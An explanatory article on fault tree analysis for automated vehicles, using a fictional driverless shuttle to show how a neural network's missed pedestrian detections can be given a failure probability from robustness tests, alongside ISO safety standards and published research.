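# Fault trees for automated vehicles with neural networks: estimating failure probabilities from robustness tests

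## Background: hazards, fault trees and neural networks in vehicles

Fault tree analysis is a method for tracing an unwanted event in a machine back to the failures that can cause it and calculating how likely the event is. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates it to 1961, when engineers used it to study a missile launch control system. Engineers later used it for power plants, aircraft and data centres. The classic manual is still *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

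Fault trees are harder to apply to automated vehicles. Many of these vehicles detect other road users with a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a network can miss a pedestrian even when every part of the vehicle works as built. Fault trees traditionally cover failures of parts, so engineers have to decide whether such a miss belongs in the tree and, if so, what probability to give it.

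### A shuttle with two ways to detect a pedestrian

The example here is a driverless shuttle on a fixed route through a town centre. The shuttle and all its numbers are fictional. It has two channels, which are separate paths of sensing and processing that can each detect the same object. In the camera channel, a neural network marks any people in the camera's images. In the radar channel, simpler software separates people from background in the radar reflections. The shuttle brakes as soon as either channel reports a person in its path.

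The hazard is that the shuttle drives on towards someone. The corresponding top event in the fault tree is that the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. Each time a pedestrian steps into the path, the braking function has to work, and engineers call this a demand. All probabilities below are per demand.

From the top event the analyst works downwards, one immediate cause at a time, and joins the causes with gates. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if at least one of its inputs occurs. An AND gate passes it upwards only if all of them occur. In words, the shuttle's tree runs like this:

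- The shuttle fails to brake if the brakes do not respond OR neither channel reports the pedestrian.
- Neither channel reports the pedestrian if the camera channel fails AND the radar channel fails.
- The camera channel fails if the camera is broken OR the network misses the pedestrian.

The analyst stops there. What remains at the bottom are the basic events, which get a probability and no further breakdown.

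| Basic event | Probability per demand |
|---|---|
| B: the brakes do not respond | 0.00001 |
| C: the camera is broken | 0.0001 |
| N: the network misses the pedestrian | 0.01 |
| R: the radar channel does not report the pedestrian, for whatever reason | 0.02 |

A fault tree covers only its own top event. The shuttle will also sometimes brake for a person who is not there, and it will do so more often with two channels that can each trigger the brakes than with one. This is a different hazard, since someone may run into the back of the shuttle, and it needs a separate tree.

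Two other gates appear in practice. A voting gate passes a failure upwards when at least a stated number of its inputs occur, such as two out of three. An INHIBIT gate, as Ruijters and Stoelinga explain in their survey *Fault Tree Analysis*, behaves like an AND gate with two inputs, one of which is a condition. The condition need not be a failure, and could be that the fog is thicker than a stated density.

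### Cut sets and the arithmetic

Before calculating anything, an analyst usually reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together cause the top event: take any one of them away and the remaining ones no longer suffice. One common procedure starts at the top and replaces each gate by its inputs until only basic events remain. For the shuttle:

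top event = B or (camera channel fails and R)
= B or ((C or N) and R)
= B or (C and R) or (N and R)

So the three minimal cut sets are {B}, {C, R} and {N, R}. Even without numbers, they show which parts have a backup. The brakes are the only item in their set, so nothing backs them up, whereas a miss by the network does harm only if the radar channel fails on the same demand.

The probabilities follow from two formulas, both of which hold only if the inputs are independent, that is, if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another. For inputs with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

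AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula is easiest to read backwards. The output stays away only if every input stays away, which has the probability (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ), and the output occurs in all remaining cases. Applied from the bottom of the shuttle's tree upwards:

- Camera channel fails: 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.010099
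- Both channels fail: 0.010099 × 0.02 = 0.00020198
- Shuttle fails to brake: 1 − (1 − 0.00020198) × (1 − 0.00001) ≈ 0.000212

That is about one failure in 4,700 demands.

A quicker way to estimate the probability of the top event is to multiply the probabilities inside each cut set and add the products. This gives 0.00001 for {B}, 0.000002 for {C, R} and 0.0002 for {N, R}, again 0.000212 in total. Engineers call this sum the rare-event approximation. It is never below the exact value, because it counts twice any demand on which two cut sets occur together. The excess hardly matters for small probabilities, but it does for large ones. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, where the sum is 1 and the true value is 0.65.

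Adding up the cut sets also shows that the pair {N, R} contributes about 94 per cent of the shuttle's total. An analyst who left the network's misses out of the tree because nothing had broken would get 0.000012, roughly an eighteenth of the total with them included.

Multiplying the probabilities of two events A and B gives the probability that both occur only if the events are independent. In general, the probability of both is P(A) × P(B given A). Ruijters and Stoelinga illustrate the error of assuming independence with an extreme case, an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The output then also has probability 0.1, but the product gives 0.01. A common cause, which is a condition that makes several components fail together, leads to a smaller error of the same kind. Heavy rain that degrades both the camera image and the radar signal would be an example.

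### A broken camera and a working network in fog

The shuttle's camera channel can miss a pedestrian because the camera's image sensor is dead and no image reaches the neural network. It can also miss a pedestrian in fog when the camera and computer are working properly. In that case, the network processes the image as usual, but its output contains no pedestrian. The result is the same for the pedestrian, but the two cases are very different for an engineer who has to estimate their probabilities.

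The dead sensor is a fault that lasts until someone repairs it. Manufacturers know roughly how often it happens, and a routine check finds it. If the camera breaks once in 120,000 hours on average and the shuttle tests it every 24 hours, a break goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. The chance that a demand comes during such a period is about 12 / 120,000, or 0.0001, the figure in the table. Jahanian derives the exact probability of finding the part out of order, which is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ) for a failure rate λ, a test interval τ and a negligible repair time. For small λτ, this is close to λτ / 2. In a worked example in the same paper, industrial sensors fail at a rate of 0.00000005 per hour and are tested every four years, which gives a probability of about 0.0009 that they are out of order.

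When a neural network misses an object, no part has broken and a mechanic has nothing to replace. A self-test in the depot would pass both before and after the miss. Installing a second copy of the same network would not help, since it would produce the same output from the same image. This is a functional failure, meaning a wrong, late or missing output from a component that is working as built. Late outputs count as failures because a detection is useless if it arrives after the last moment for braking. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), a hazard analysis of neural networks in driving perception, treats slow processing as a separate safety risk from the failure to detect objects in unseen conditions. It rates the severity of the latter as fatal injury.

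Engineers in this field call the fog a threat, meaning a condition that can make the network fail. Other threats include glare, sensor noise and a partly hidden pedestrian. The word doesn't imply an attacker. Fault tree analysts already distinguish failures by the conditions in which they occur. If a pressure tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld, they call it a primary failure. If it bursts because the pressure rose above the rating, they call it a secondary failure. A missed detection in thick fog resembles the secondary failure, but a tank comes with a rated pressure, while a neural network has no specified limit for fog, so someone has to find that limit by testing.

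In the fault tree calculation, the miss can be given what Jahanian calls a fixed probability, which does not depend on any repair process. It is harder to say where that probability should come from, and some engineers doubt that software has a failure probability at all. The conditions around the shuttle do vary at random, though, with fog on one demand and clear air on the next.

Published numbers often leave this variation out. Conejo, Puig and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a fault tree for the control software of an automated Renault Mégane, with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.002 for seven events. These come from experiments under nominal conditions, but the most critical scenario in their hazard analysis combines dense traffic, pedestrians trying to cross and adverse weather. The gap matters little for their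 purpose, because they needed the tree mainly as the starting point for a system that supervises the car while it drives. Estimating the risk in adverse weather would require new measurements.

### What the standards cover

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of the subject. The division roughly matches the difference between the Monday and Tuesday examples.

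ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which means hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as the dead image sensor or faults in the electronics that control the brakes. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the vehicle is in the situation concerned and how well a driver could still control it. The rating determines how strict the development has to be. The published edition dates from 2018. A successor is being prepared, and the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as verification, went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope statement explicitly excludes the systems' nominal performance, which is how well they work when nothing is wrong with them.

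That is where ISO 21448 comes in. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because the specification has a gap or because a component does not perform well enough. It also takes in misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and it excludes cybersecurity and the faults that belong to ISO 26262. The network's miss in fog is squarely its subject. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, work through a case in which the two standards lead to different conclusions about one feature. The feature lets a driver take both hands off the wheel inside its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. If the perception software wrongly judges the road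 to be inside that domain, the feature switches on where it should not. Under ISO 26262 the hazard fell into the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448 the same hazard called for a further assessment of the remaining risk. (The group then assumed, for the sake of illustration, that this risk was too high, so the case demonstrates a procedure and not a measured danger.)

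ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A robustness test can help directly only with the known ones, because someone has to think of a condition, such as fog, before testing for it. The first edition, from 2022, remains current, but ISO began studying a working draft for its revision on 3 July 2026.

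ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in road vehicles, chiefly machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies, so it applies to both of the shuttle's mornings. It leaves the hazard analysis of the vehicle to those two older standards. It also sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, on the grounds that the applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast. Each project has to make its own argument that its AI components are safe, which can include numerical targets. This first edition appeared in December 2024, and ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. A full series of standards is now in preparation. ISO's *Road Vehicles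 — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements, both entered the committee's work programme on 7 October 2026.

### From the hazard to a probability

The proposal to give the network's miss a probability by way of robustness tests joins these pieces into a chain of six steps. For the shuttle they would look like this:

1. Find the hazards. Engineers list the ways in which the shuttle could hurt someone, and choose "fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path" as a top event.
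2. Build the tree, with the network's functional failures among the basic events, next to the broken parts.
3. Set a failure budget for the network, which is the highest failure probability that the analysis allows it. The budget follows from a numerical target for the top event and from what the radar channel and the brakes contribute.
4. Test robustness. Engineers show the network pedestrians in thicker and thicker fog and record how often it misses them. The highest intensity up to which the miss rate stays at or below an allowed rate is the robustness threshold.
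5. Estimate the threat. Weather records or data from the route indicate on what share of demands the fog will be thicker than the threshold. This share is the exceedance probability.
6. Combine. The engineers turn the results of steps 4 and 5 into a value for N, recalculate the tree and compare the outcome with the budget and the target. If it is too high, they can improve the network, add a channel or keep the shuttle in the depot on foggy days.

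## Whether a neural network can have a failure probability

The shuttle's fault tree gives event N, a miss by the neural network, a probability of 0.01. Some safety engineers would object to this entry whatever its size. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so chance plays no part in what it does.
2. Its errors are design faults. They come from its training data and its structure, every copy has them from the first day, and they do not develop through wear.
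3. ISO 26262 assigns failure rates to random hardware failures. It treats software faults as systematic, meaning that they have a fixed cause in the design, and counters them with rules for careful development.
4. So N should not have a failure probability at all.

The premise about repeatable outputs is right for networks that don't change after training. Braband and Schäbe (2022) discuss only such networks in *Anwendung Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bahntechnik für sicherheitsrelevante Anwendungen*. They note that if such a network gets an example wrong during validation, it will get the same example wrong in service, and probably similar ones too. They acknowledge that one could call this a systematic error.

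The premise about standards also describes them accurately. The lack of a failure probability does little harm for ordinary software if careful development has made its faults negligible, but that is harder to believe of a neural network. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) mentions code inspections and measures of how much of the code the tests have run among the practices in ISO 26262, and neither makes much sense for hundreds of millions of learned weights. A developer could follow every rule for the program that runs the network and still have a network that fails to detect people in fog.

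Nuclear engineers had the same dispute about ordinary software in the 1990s. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) points out that an analyst who leaves software out of a fault tree has in effect assumed that it never fails. The analyst can instead assume that it always fails, and the designer then has to make the plant survive without it. For the shuttle's top event, the first assumption gives the 0.000012 already calculated and the second gives 0.02, a range too wide to be of much use. The committee preferred to estimate a probability, although it acknowledged a controversy over whether software fails randomly at all. It also concluded that such estimates do not differ much from those for other rare events. One member, Nancy Leveson, did not agree with this conclusion.

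### A fixed network and random demands

The usual reply to the objection is that the chance comes from outside the network. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so whether it would miss the pedestrian on a given demand is fixed. But nobody knows which demand will come next, so there is an ordinary probability that it will be one on which the network misses the pedestrian.

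*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* likewise treats each run of a program as a Bernoulli trial, a random operation with two possible outcomes and a fixed probability of success. The idea has been around in software engineering for more than forty years, and assessors have used it successfully on software that protects British nuclear power plants. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Littlewood and Ladkin (2015) consider such statistical evaluation increasingly important but found little practical guidance on how to do it.

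In symbols, the probability of a functional failure is

P(N) = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx

Here x stands for everything that reaches the network during one demand. The failure indicator I(x) is 1 if the network fails on x and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is the probability density of the operational profile. The integral adds up the probability of all the inputs on which the network fails. Once engineers have fixed the profile, the integral has a single value, which they can estimate by dividing the input space into small cells.

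The formula also works for a network that isn't perfectly repeatable. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* notes that some software failures depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. The shuttle's network might process the same images in time on one occasion and too late on the next. I(x) then becomes the probability of failure on that input, which can be any number between 0 and 1.

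Suppose the shuttle's network misses every pedestrian in dense fog and 0.2 per cent of pedestrians otherwise. If 0.8 per cent of demands on the route fall in dense fog, then

P(N) = 0.008 × 1 + 0.992 × 0.002 ≈ 0.01

which is the figure in the fault tree. Now the manufacturer sells the same shuttle to two other towns. The radar channel and the brakes, let us assume, work equally well everywhere.

| Route | Demands in dense fog | P(N) | Shuttle fails to brake |
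|---|---|---|---|
| Original town centre | 0.8% | 0.010 | 0.00021 |
| Harbour town | 5% | 0.052 | 0.00105 |
| Dry inland town | none | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

The probability of the top event differs by a factor of about 20 between the harbour and the inland town, although the network's weights are the same. P(N) therefore depends on both the network and its environment. Retraining the network changes I(x), and a new route, a new season or a new school beside the old route changes p(x). Either change makes the old figure obsolete. Braband and Schäbe accordingly list an unchanging operating environment among their minimum requirements for AI in railways, a requirement that a public road can hardly meet.

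How often a piece of hardware fails can also depend on where it is, as with the network. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the example of design faults that make hardware very vulnerable to corrosion or electromagnetic interference.

The urn analogy is misleading in one way, because fog lasts for hours and so black balls tend to come out in long runs. The 0.01 is an average over many days, but an operator who sees dense fog should expect the network to miss everyone.

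### Burton's causal model

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, separates the steps that lead from a flawed network to a dangerous action. The model adapts a standard chain from dependability engineering, in which a fault leads to an error and the error to a failure. For the shuttle it might look like this:

- The training images contain hardly any fog. This is the cause.
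- As a result, the network has learned to find people by sharp outlines, which fog blurs. Burton calls such a weakness an insufficiency.
- A pedestrian steps out in dense fog, which is the triggering condition.
- The network's output contains no pedestrian. This is an error.
- The software that processes the output does not make up for the error, and the camera channel reports nobody. Only now has the system failed.

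The objectors are right that the insufficiency is systematic, since it is permanently present in every copy of the network. But it causes a failure only when a triggering condition occurs, and that happens at random. I think this resolves most of the dispute.

The model also helps decide what I(x) should count. A missed detection in one image is an error but not necessarily a failure, because the shuttle takes many images before it has to brake. Burton's example requirement is that, in any sequence of a set number of images, the system detects each pedestrian within a critical range well enough to avoid a collision. So x should be the whole sequence rather than a single image.

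In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues consider a detector that they assume to be right 90.2 per cent of the time. If it looks at three independent images and two detections are enough, the figure rises to 97.3 per cent. This gain depends on the images being independent. In dense fog, the shuttle's network misses the pedestrian in all three images, so the vote doesn't help. Burton adds that later software can filter out scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones.

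Burton writes the probability as a sum over separate inputs, the discrete form of the integral, and then substitutes a measured failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of inputs tested. This rate gives each tested input the same weight. If half of the test sequences showed dense fog, the shuttle's network would fail on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 50.1 per cent of them, about fifty times its P(N) in the town centre. The test inputs therefore have to follow the operational profile, or the analyst has to correct for the difference.

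Burton concedes that nobody can fully characterise the profile for something as complex as automated driving, so every calculated failure rate is an approximation. This is a serious difficulty, but it differs from the original objection, because a failure probability can exist even if nobody knows it well. An analyst can show the uncertainty by entering a histogram in the tree instead of a single number.

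### An accurate network that fails in every dense fog

Developers more often publish test scores than failure probabilities. Suppose they test the shuttle's network on 10,000 images with one pedestrian each, ten of them in dense fog. The network misses those ten and about 20 others, so it finds 99.7 per cent of the pedestrians. Most people would call this an accurate network. (The exact term for this score is recall, the share of the pedestrians present that the network detects.)

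The network still has no robustness to dense fog. Borg and colleagues define robustness as the degree to which a component functions correctly with invalid inputs or in stressful conditions, and reliability as the probability that it does its job without failure for a desired period in specified environments. The network's reliability per demand is 1 − P(N), which is 99 per cent in the original town and about 95 per cent in the harbour town. Its accuracy on the 10,000 images is 99.7 per cent in both cases.

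Safety, which they define as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury, depends on the whole shuttle and how people use it. The operator can lower the risk by keeping the shuttle in the depot during dense fog, but this doesn't make the network more robust. A shuttle with failing brakes would be unsafe even if its network detected every person.

Recall can serve as an estimate of reliability if the test images resemble the demands on the route. safe.trAIn (2025), a project on automated regional trains, relates its safety target to recall and allows a failure probability of 1 per cent per demand. It chose a probability per demand because such trains rarely encounter obstacles. According to the project's slides, the standards contain no generally accepted method for showing that an AI component meets a required safety level.

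Si and colleagues warn against taking the probability from the confidence score that a detector usually attaches to each detection. The score reflects how well the input fits the function that the network has learned, which may not match the probability that the detection is correct. Developers can adjust the scores so that, for example, about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Even adjusted scores apply only to objects that the network has detected, so they don't cover N, which concerns a pedestrian it has missed.

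Si and colleagues propose a measure called functional reliability. It weights and combines recall, precision (the share of reported pedestrians who are really there) and how closely the detected outline fits the person. They would calculate it separately for different distances, such as 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres. The measure could help an engineer choose between two detectors, but its weights reflect a balance between safety and passenger comfort, so the result is a score rather than a probability and doesn't belong in a fault tree.

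### Lambda AI and the budget for random failures

In *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, Putzer and Wozniak (2020) suggest a figure for neural networks, λ_AI, that is conceptually similar to the hardware failure rate λ in ISO 26262. They treat AI as a third kind of technology besides hardware and software, with a separate development template for each type of AI. Developers hand over the finished component together with its λ_AI. Putzer and Wozniak describe λ_AI as a confidence level that has to be calculated differently from λ, but they left its definition to later papers.

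Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, had already complained that Putzer gave no concise definition in a 2019 talk, and they repeated the complaint in 2022. The complaint is fair. A hardware λ is a number of failures per hour, so lower is better, whereas one would expect a higher confidence level to be better. A development process also cannot yield a failure rate without an operational profile. Multiplying P(N) by the number of demands per hour could fill the gap. With two demands an hour, the shuttle would have a λ_AI of 0.02 misses per hour, but only on its original route.

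Braband and Schäbe accept that an AI system has a failure probability. They regard machine learning as a form of statistics, comparable to fitting a line through a set of points, and conclude that part of the budget for dangerous random failures should go to the AI. They work under IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest.

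In their worked example, a classifier sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured value. The values of left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the classifier calls everything above a boundary z "right". The probability that it puts a left object on the wrong side is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is no greater than u. A boundary 1.96 standard deviations above the mean gives an α of 0.025. In practice the developers have to estimate m and σ from a sample. Braband and Schäbe therefore insert the unfavourable ends of the confidence intervals, and add 2γ for the chance that the true values lie outside them. At level 1 the whole system may fail on at most 0.1 of demands. They give 0.05 of this to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, which can use it up with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.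 At level 4 the entire allowance is 0.0001.

Braband and Schäbe sometimes attribute such errors to random behaviour of the software itself, but their own example does not support this. The classifier's boundary is fixed after training, and only the objects vary, like the balls drawn from the urn.

They call the example academic because it assumes the true distributions are known. For realistic data, they pose a challenge that they leave open. Someone receives a set of points in a plane, sorted into two classes by an unknown rule, and trains a classifier on them. What assumptions, checkable in practice, would give this person a safety argument that satisfies an existing standard? If there are none, they write, at least some classes of AI algorithm should not be used in safety-related systems.

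For now, they see two ways of avoiding the problem. Engineers can use AI only where its errors harm nobody, or they can have a simpler conventional system check every dangerous decision. The shuttle's radar channel partly provides such a check, but it fails on one demand in 50. In their 2022 article, Braband and Schäbe add that users of AI will probably have to tolerate some errors and therefore a certain hazard rate. They expect tests and operating experience to be enough only for low safety levels, and analytical models of the data to be necessary for higher ones.

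### Open roads and ordinary software

*What's Really Different with AI* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers and engineers from the vehicle, rail and chip industries, argues that many of the difficulties blamed on AI come from the open environment and would affect any automated vehicle, however it was programmed.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical car that passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car drives too fast to stop because its specification does not mention hidden areas that may contain people. A program written entirely by hand from the same specification would have the same gap. In a system with machine learning, the gap would also show up in the training data, and the developers could then add and label scenes with hidden areas.

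This weakens the objection to P(N), though the paper isn't mainly about failure probabilities. The shuttle's radar software contains no neural network, but it can also fail on a difficult demand while every part works. Its failure probability of 0.02 depends on the route, as the network's 0.01 does. Anyone who rejects a probability for N because its failures are systematic would also have to reject much of the figure for R, leaving a fault tree that covers little besides broken parts.

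But the argument does not make P(N) easier to find. If developers cannot foresee everything a vehicle will meet, they do not fully know p(x), for a network or any other component. Nolte and colleagues also concede that some problems are specific to AI. Engineers cannot follow the internal workings of a large network, and a slight change in the input can cause a large change in the output. I(x) may therefore jump between 0 and 1 for inputs that look almost alike. For example, a network may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same person in the next, where the fog is only slightly thicker.

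## Building the fault tree and setting the network's failure budget

Whether a failure probability of 0.01 per demand is acceptable depends on the harm a miss can cause and on how the rest of the vehicle responds. The analysis therefore starts with the hazard and ends with the network.

### Rating the hazard

ISO 26262 rates severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are likely to kill), exposure to the situation from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3, where C3 means hardly anyone could still prevent the accident. Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. S3, E4 and C3 give D, the strictest level, and each step down on any scale lowers the result by one level. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

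If the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path, it could kill them, so the severity is S3. The shuttle drives among pedestrians on every trip, so the exposure is E4. The controllability is C3 because there is no driver to step in and a person who has just walked out may not get away in time. Together, these ratings make the hazard ASIL D.

In *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, Schönemann, Winner and colleagues list such ratings for automated valet parking, in which an empty car finds a space in a garage. They rate a collision with a person ASIL C, with another vehicle ASIL B, and with an object ASIL A. ASIL D applies if the parking function switches on outside the garage or if the data link between the garage and the car is corrupt.

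These ratings don't depend on how often the failure happens, so the fault tree has to supply the frequency.

### How a detection can be wrong

Schönemann and colleagues place an OR gate below the hazard, with three inputs: the car senses its surroundings wrongly, plans a harmful path, or carries out the plan wrongly. They divide sensing errors into errors about whether an object exists, what kind of object it is, and its size, position and speed.

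The same exercise for the output of the shuttle's network gives this list:

| Error | Example | What the shuttle does |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The output contains no person | Drives on |
| False | The network reports a litter bin as a person | Brakes for no reason |
| Late | The report comes after the last moment for braking | Stops too late |
| Misplaced | The network puts a person in the path on the pavement | Drives on |
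| Misplaced | The network puts a person on the pavement in the path | Brakes for no reason |

Event N has to cover everything in this list that makes the shuttle drive on or stop too late, so from here on, a miss by the network means that the shuttle gets no usable detection in time. Needless braking belongs in the separate tree for that hazard.

To count "late" and "misplaced" reports, we need limits for both, which we can calculate from geometry. Schönemann and colleagues take a lane 2.75 metres wide and a vehicle 2.50 metres wide, which leaves 12.5 centimetres on each side. The car's errors in locating itself and the other object must together stay below that, so if they are equal, each can be at most 6.25 centimetres. For a garage with spaces 2.30 metres wide and cars about 2 metres wide, the limit is 7.5 centimetres for each error. They also calculate that the sensors must cover at least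 27.5 metres if the car meets a human-driven car head-on and the human needs 1.5 seconds to react. In that case, a network that first reports the other car at 15 metres has failed, even if the report is accurate.

### The same weakness with and without an attacker

A network can miss an object because of the weather or because somebody has tampered with the scene. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska and colleagues analyse both in one procedure. They join the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 to the security analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. (Security engineers call an attack a threat. Here, "threat" keeps its meaning of a condition such as fog.)

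Both analyses start from one description of the system, in which camera images go in and a list of objects, or an image with every region labelled, goes on to the planning software. The group then takes five known limitations of neural networks and looks for a hazard and for possible attacks under each. It rates the hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and the attacks by their impact and by how feasible they are. Some of the results:

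| Limitation | Hazard | Example of an attack | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation beyond the training data | The car fails to detect objects in unseen conditions | Putting an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
| High demand for computing power | The car brakes or steers too late | Flickering lights that slow the network down | Medium |
| Lack of explainability | Failure modes stay hidden during operation | Causing errors that nobody can trace | Medium |
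| Implausible outputs, such as floating pedestrians | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres | Placing an object that makes no sense in the scene | Medium |
| Lack of robustness | Crafted inputs cause a missed detection or a crash | A sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road | High |

Fog comes under generalisation in this scheme, although most engineers would call a fog test a robustness test. The hazard listed under robustness covers only inputs that someone has crafted.

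Implausible outputs get a controllability rating of C2 because a driver could possibly regain control, while a late response gets C3 because no driver could take over in time. The shuttle has no driver, so the milder C2 rating would not apply to it.

Pavlitska and colleagues assigned the risk levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts, and they considered only cameras. The list is therefore more useful for finding events than for ranking them. The security half also can't supply probabilities for a fault tree, because a "medium" feasibility rating doesn't measure how often an attack occurs. Weather records show how often fog occurs, but an attacker chooses the time and place. The shuttle's event N covers only conditions that nobody created deliberately, and attacks need a separate argument.

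### Broken parts and functional failures in one tree

A fault tree for a whole vehicle soon becomes too large for one person to draw. Component fault trees divide the work by giving each component its own small tree, which shows the failures that arrive at its inputs and those that leave at its outputs. Connecting the outputs to the inputs as in the vehicle itself produces the tree for the system. The logic is the same as in an ordinary fault tree, but different experts can draw the parts and reuse them in other projects.

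Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, extends this to component fault and deficiency trees. A deficiency is a weakness of a component together with the condition that triggers it, and it stands in the tree next to the broken parts. For the shuttle, it might look like this:

- The camera contains the basic event "camera broken". Its output failure is "no image".
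- The network receives "no image" as an input failure. It also contains the deficiency "misses people in dense fog". Either one leads to the output failure "no detection".
- The braking software receives "no detection" from the camera channel and from the radar channel, and joins them with an AND gate.

Zeller's team at Siemens tried the method on PANORover, a small rover that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. It measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a neural network called YOLO and combines the two. The team considered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, and drew a fault tree element for every component, working from the actuators back to the sensors. They used the minimal cut sets to find where the rover lacked a safety measure against a broken part or a weakness of the network.

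The rover's fault tree has no probabilities because no method for quantifying deficiencies was available. Zeller lists this as an open point and suggests Bayesian networks as a possible solution. He also doubts that the weakness and its trigger should always share one symbol.

In the shuttle's fault tree, an INHIBIT gate separates the probability of the fog, 0.008 per demand, from the probability that the network misses a pedestrian in such fog, which is 1. To adapt the tree to the harbour town, the analyst only has to change the fog probability to 0.05. If the tree treated the fog and the network's weakness as a single deficiency, it would show only the product of the two probabilities, and the analyst would have to separate them again.

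### Errors that add up over time

A basic event in an ordinary fault tree either happens or doesn't, but a detector can miss a few images without causing harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, therefore build fault trees whose nodes are sequences of errors over time. A node might be "the detector misses the object in at least 19 of 150 images". Their MoSAFE method works backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to identify which sequences are dangerous.

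Their worked example is a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres per hour. It is 117.5 metres away and wants to stop 5 metres short. At every moment the car applies the braking

a = v² / (2 × (d − 5))

where v is its speed and d the distance to the obstacle. At the start this is 15² / (2 × 112.5) = 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle, and the car stops after 15 seconds. If the detection drops out, the car stops braking and accelerates again, up to its original speed. When the obstacle reappears, the car is closer and faster than it should be, and has to brake harder. It can still stop as long as the required braking stays below its maximum of 8 metres per second squared.

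Czarnecki and Kuwajima then calculate how long the braking can fail in total before a collision becomes possible, assuming the worst timing throughout. In one case, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second, but a single interruption of only 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result.

| Total time without braking | Worst possible impact speed | Highest severity |
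|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The severities apply to belted people in the front seats of the approaching car. The table would have to be much stricter for a pedestrian in front of the shuttle.

With ten time steps per second, the approach has 150 steps, and a collision is possible from 19 steps without braking. The fault tree has three nodes, one below the other:

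- The car fails to brake in at least 19 of 150 steps.
- This happens exactly when the tracker reports no obstacle in at least 19 steps. (The tracker is the software that follows an object from image to image.)
- That can only happen if the network misses the obstacle in at least 19 of 150 images.

The tracker keeps following an object through a few images in which the network misses it, so it removes some of the network's errors and never adds any. The collision therefore requires at least 19 misses, although 19 scattered misses may do no harm. The probability of at least 19 misses is thus an upper limit for the probability of the top event, which is enough to set the budget.

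The tree can also have branches for other faults, such as the car underestimating its own speed and braking too weakly. If speed errors and missed detections are independent and both rare, the probability of hazardous braking is roughly the sum of their probabilities. Some of these errors have too little effect to need a branch. Braking 14 per cent too weakly throughout makes the car overshoot by less than 2.5 centimetres, and even braking 50 per cent too weakly uses less than 2 of the 5 metres available.

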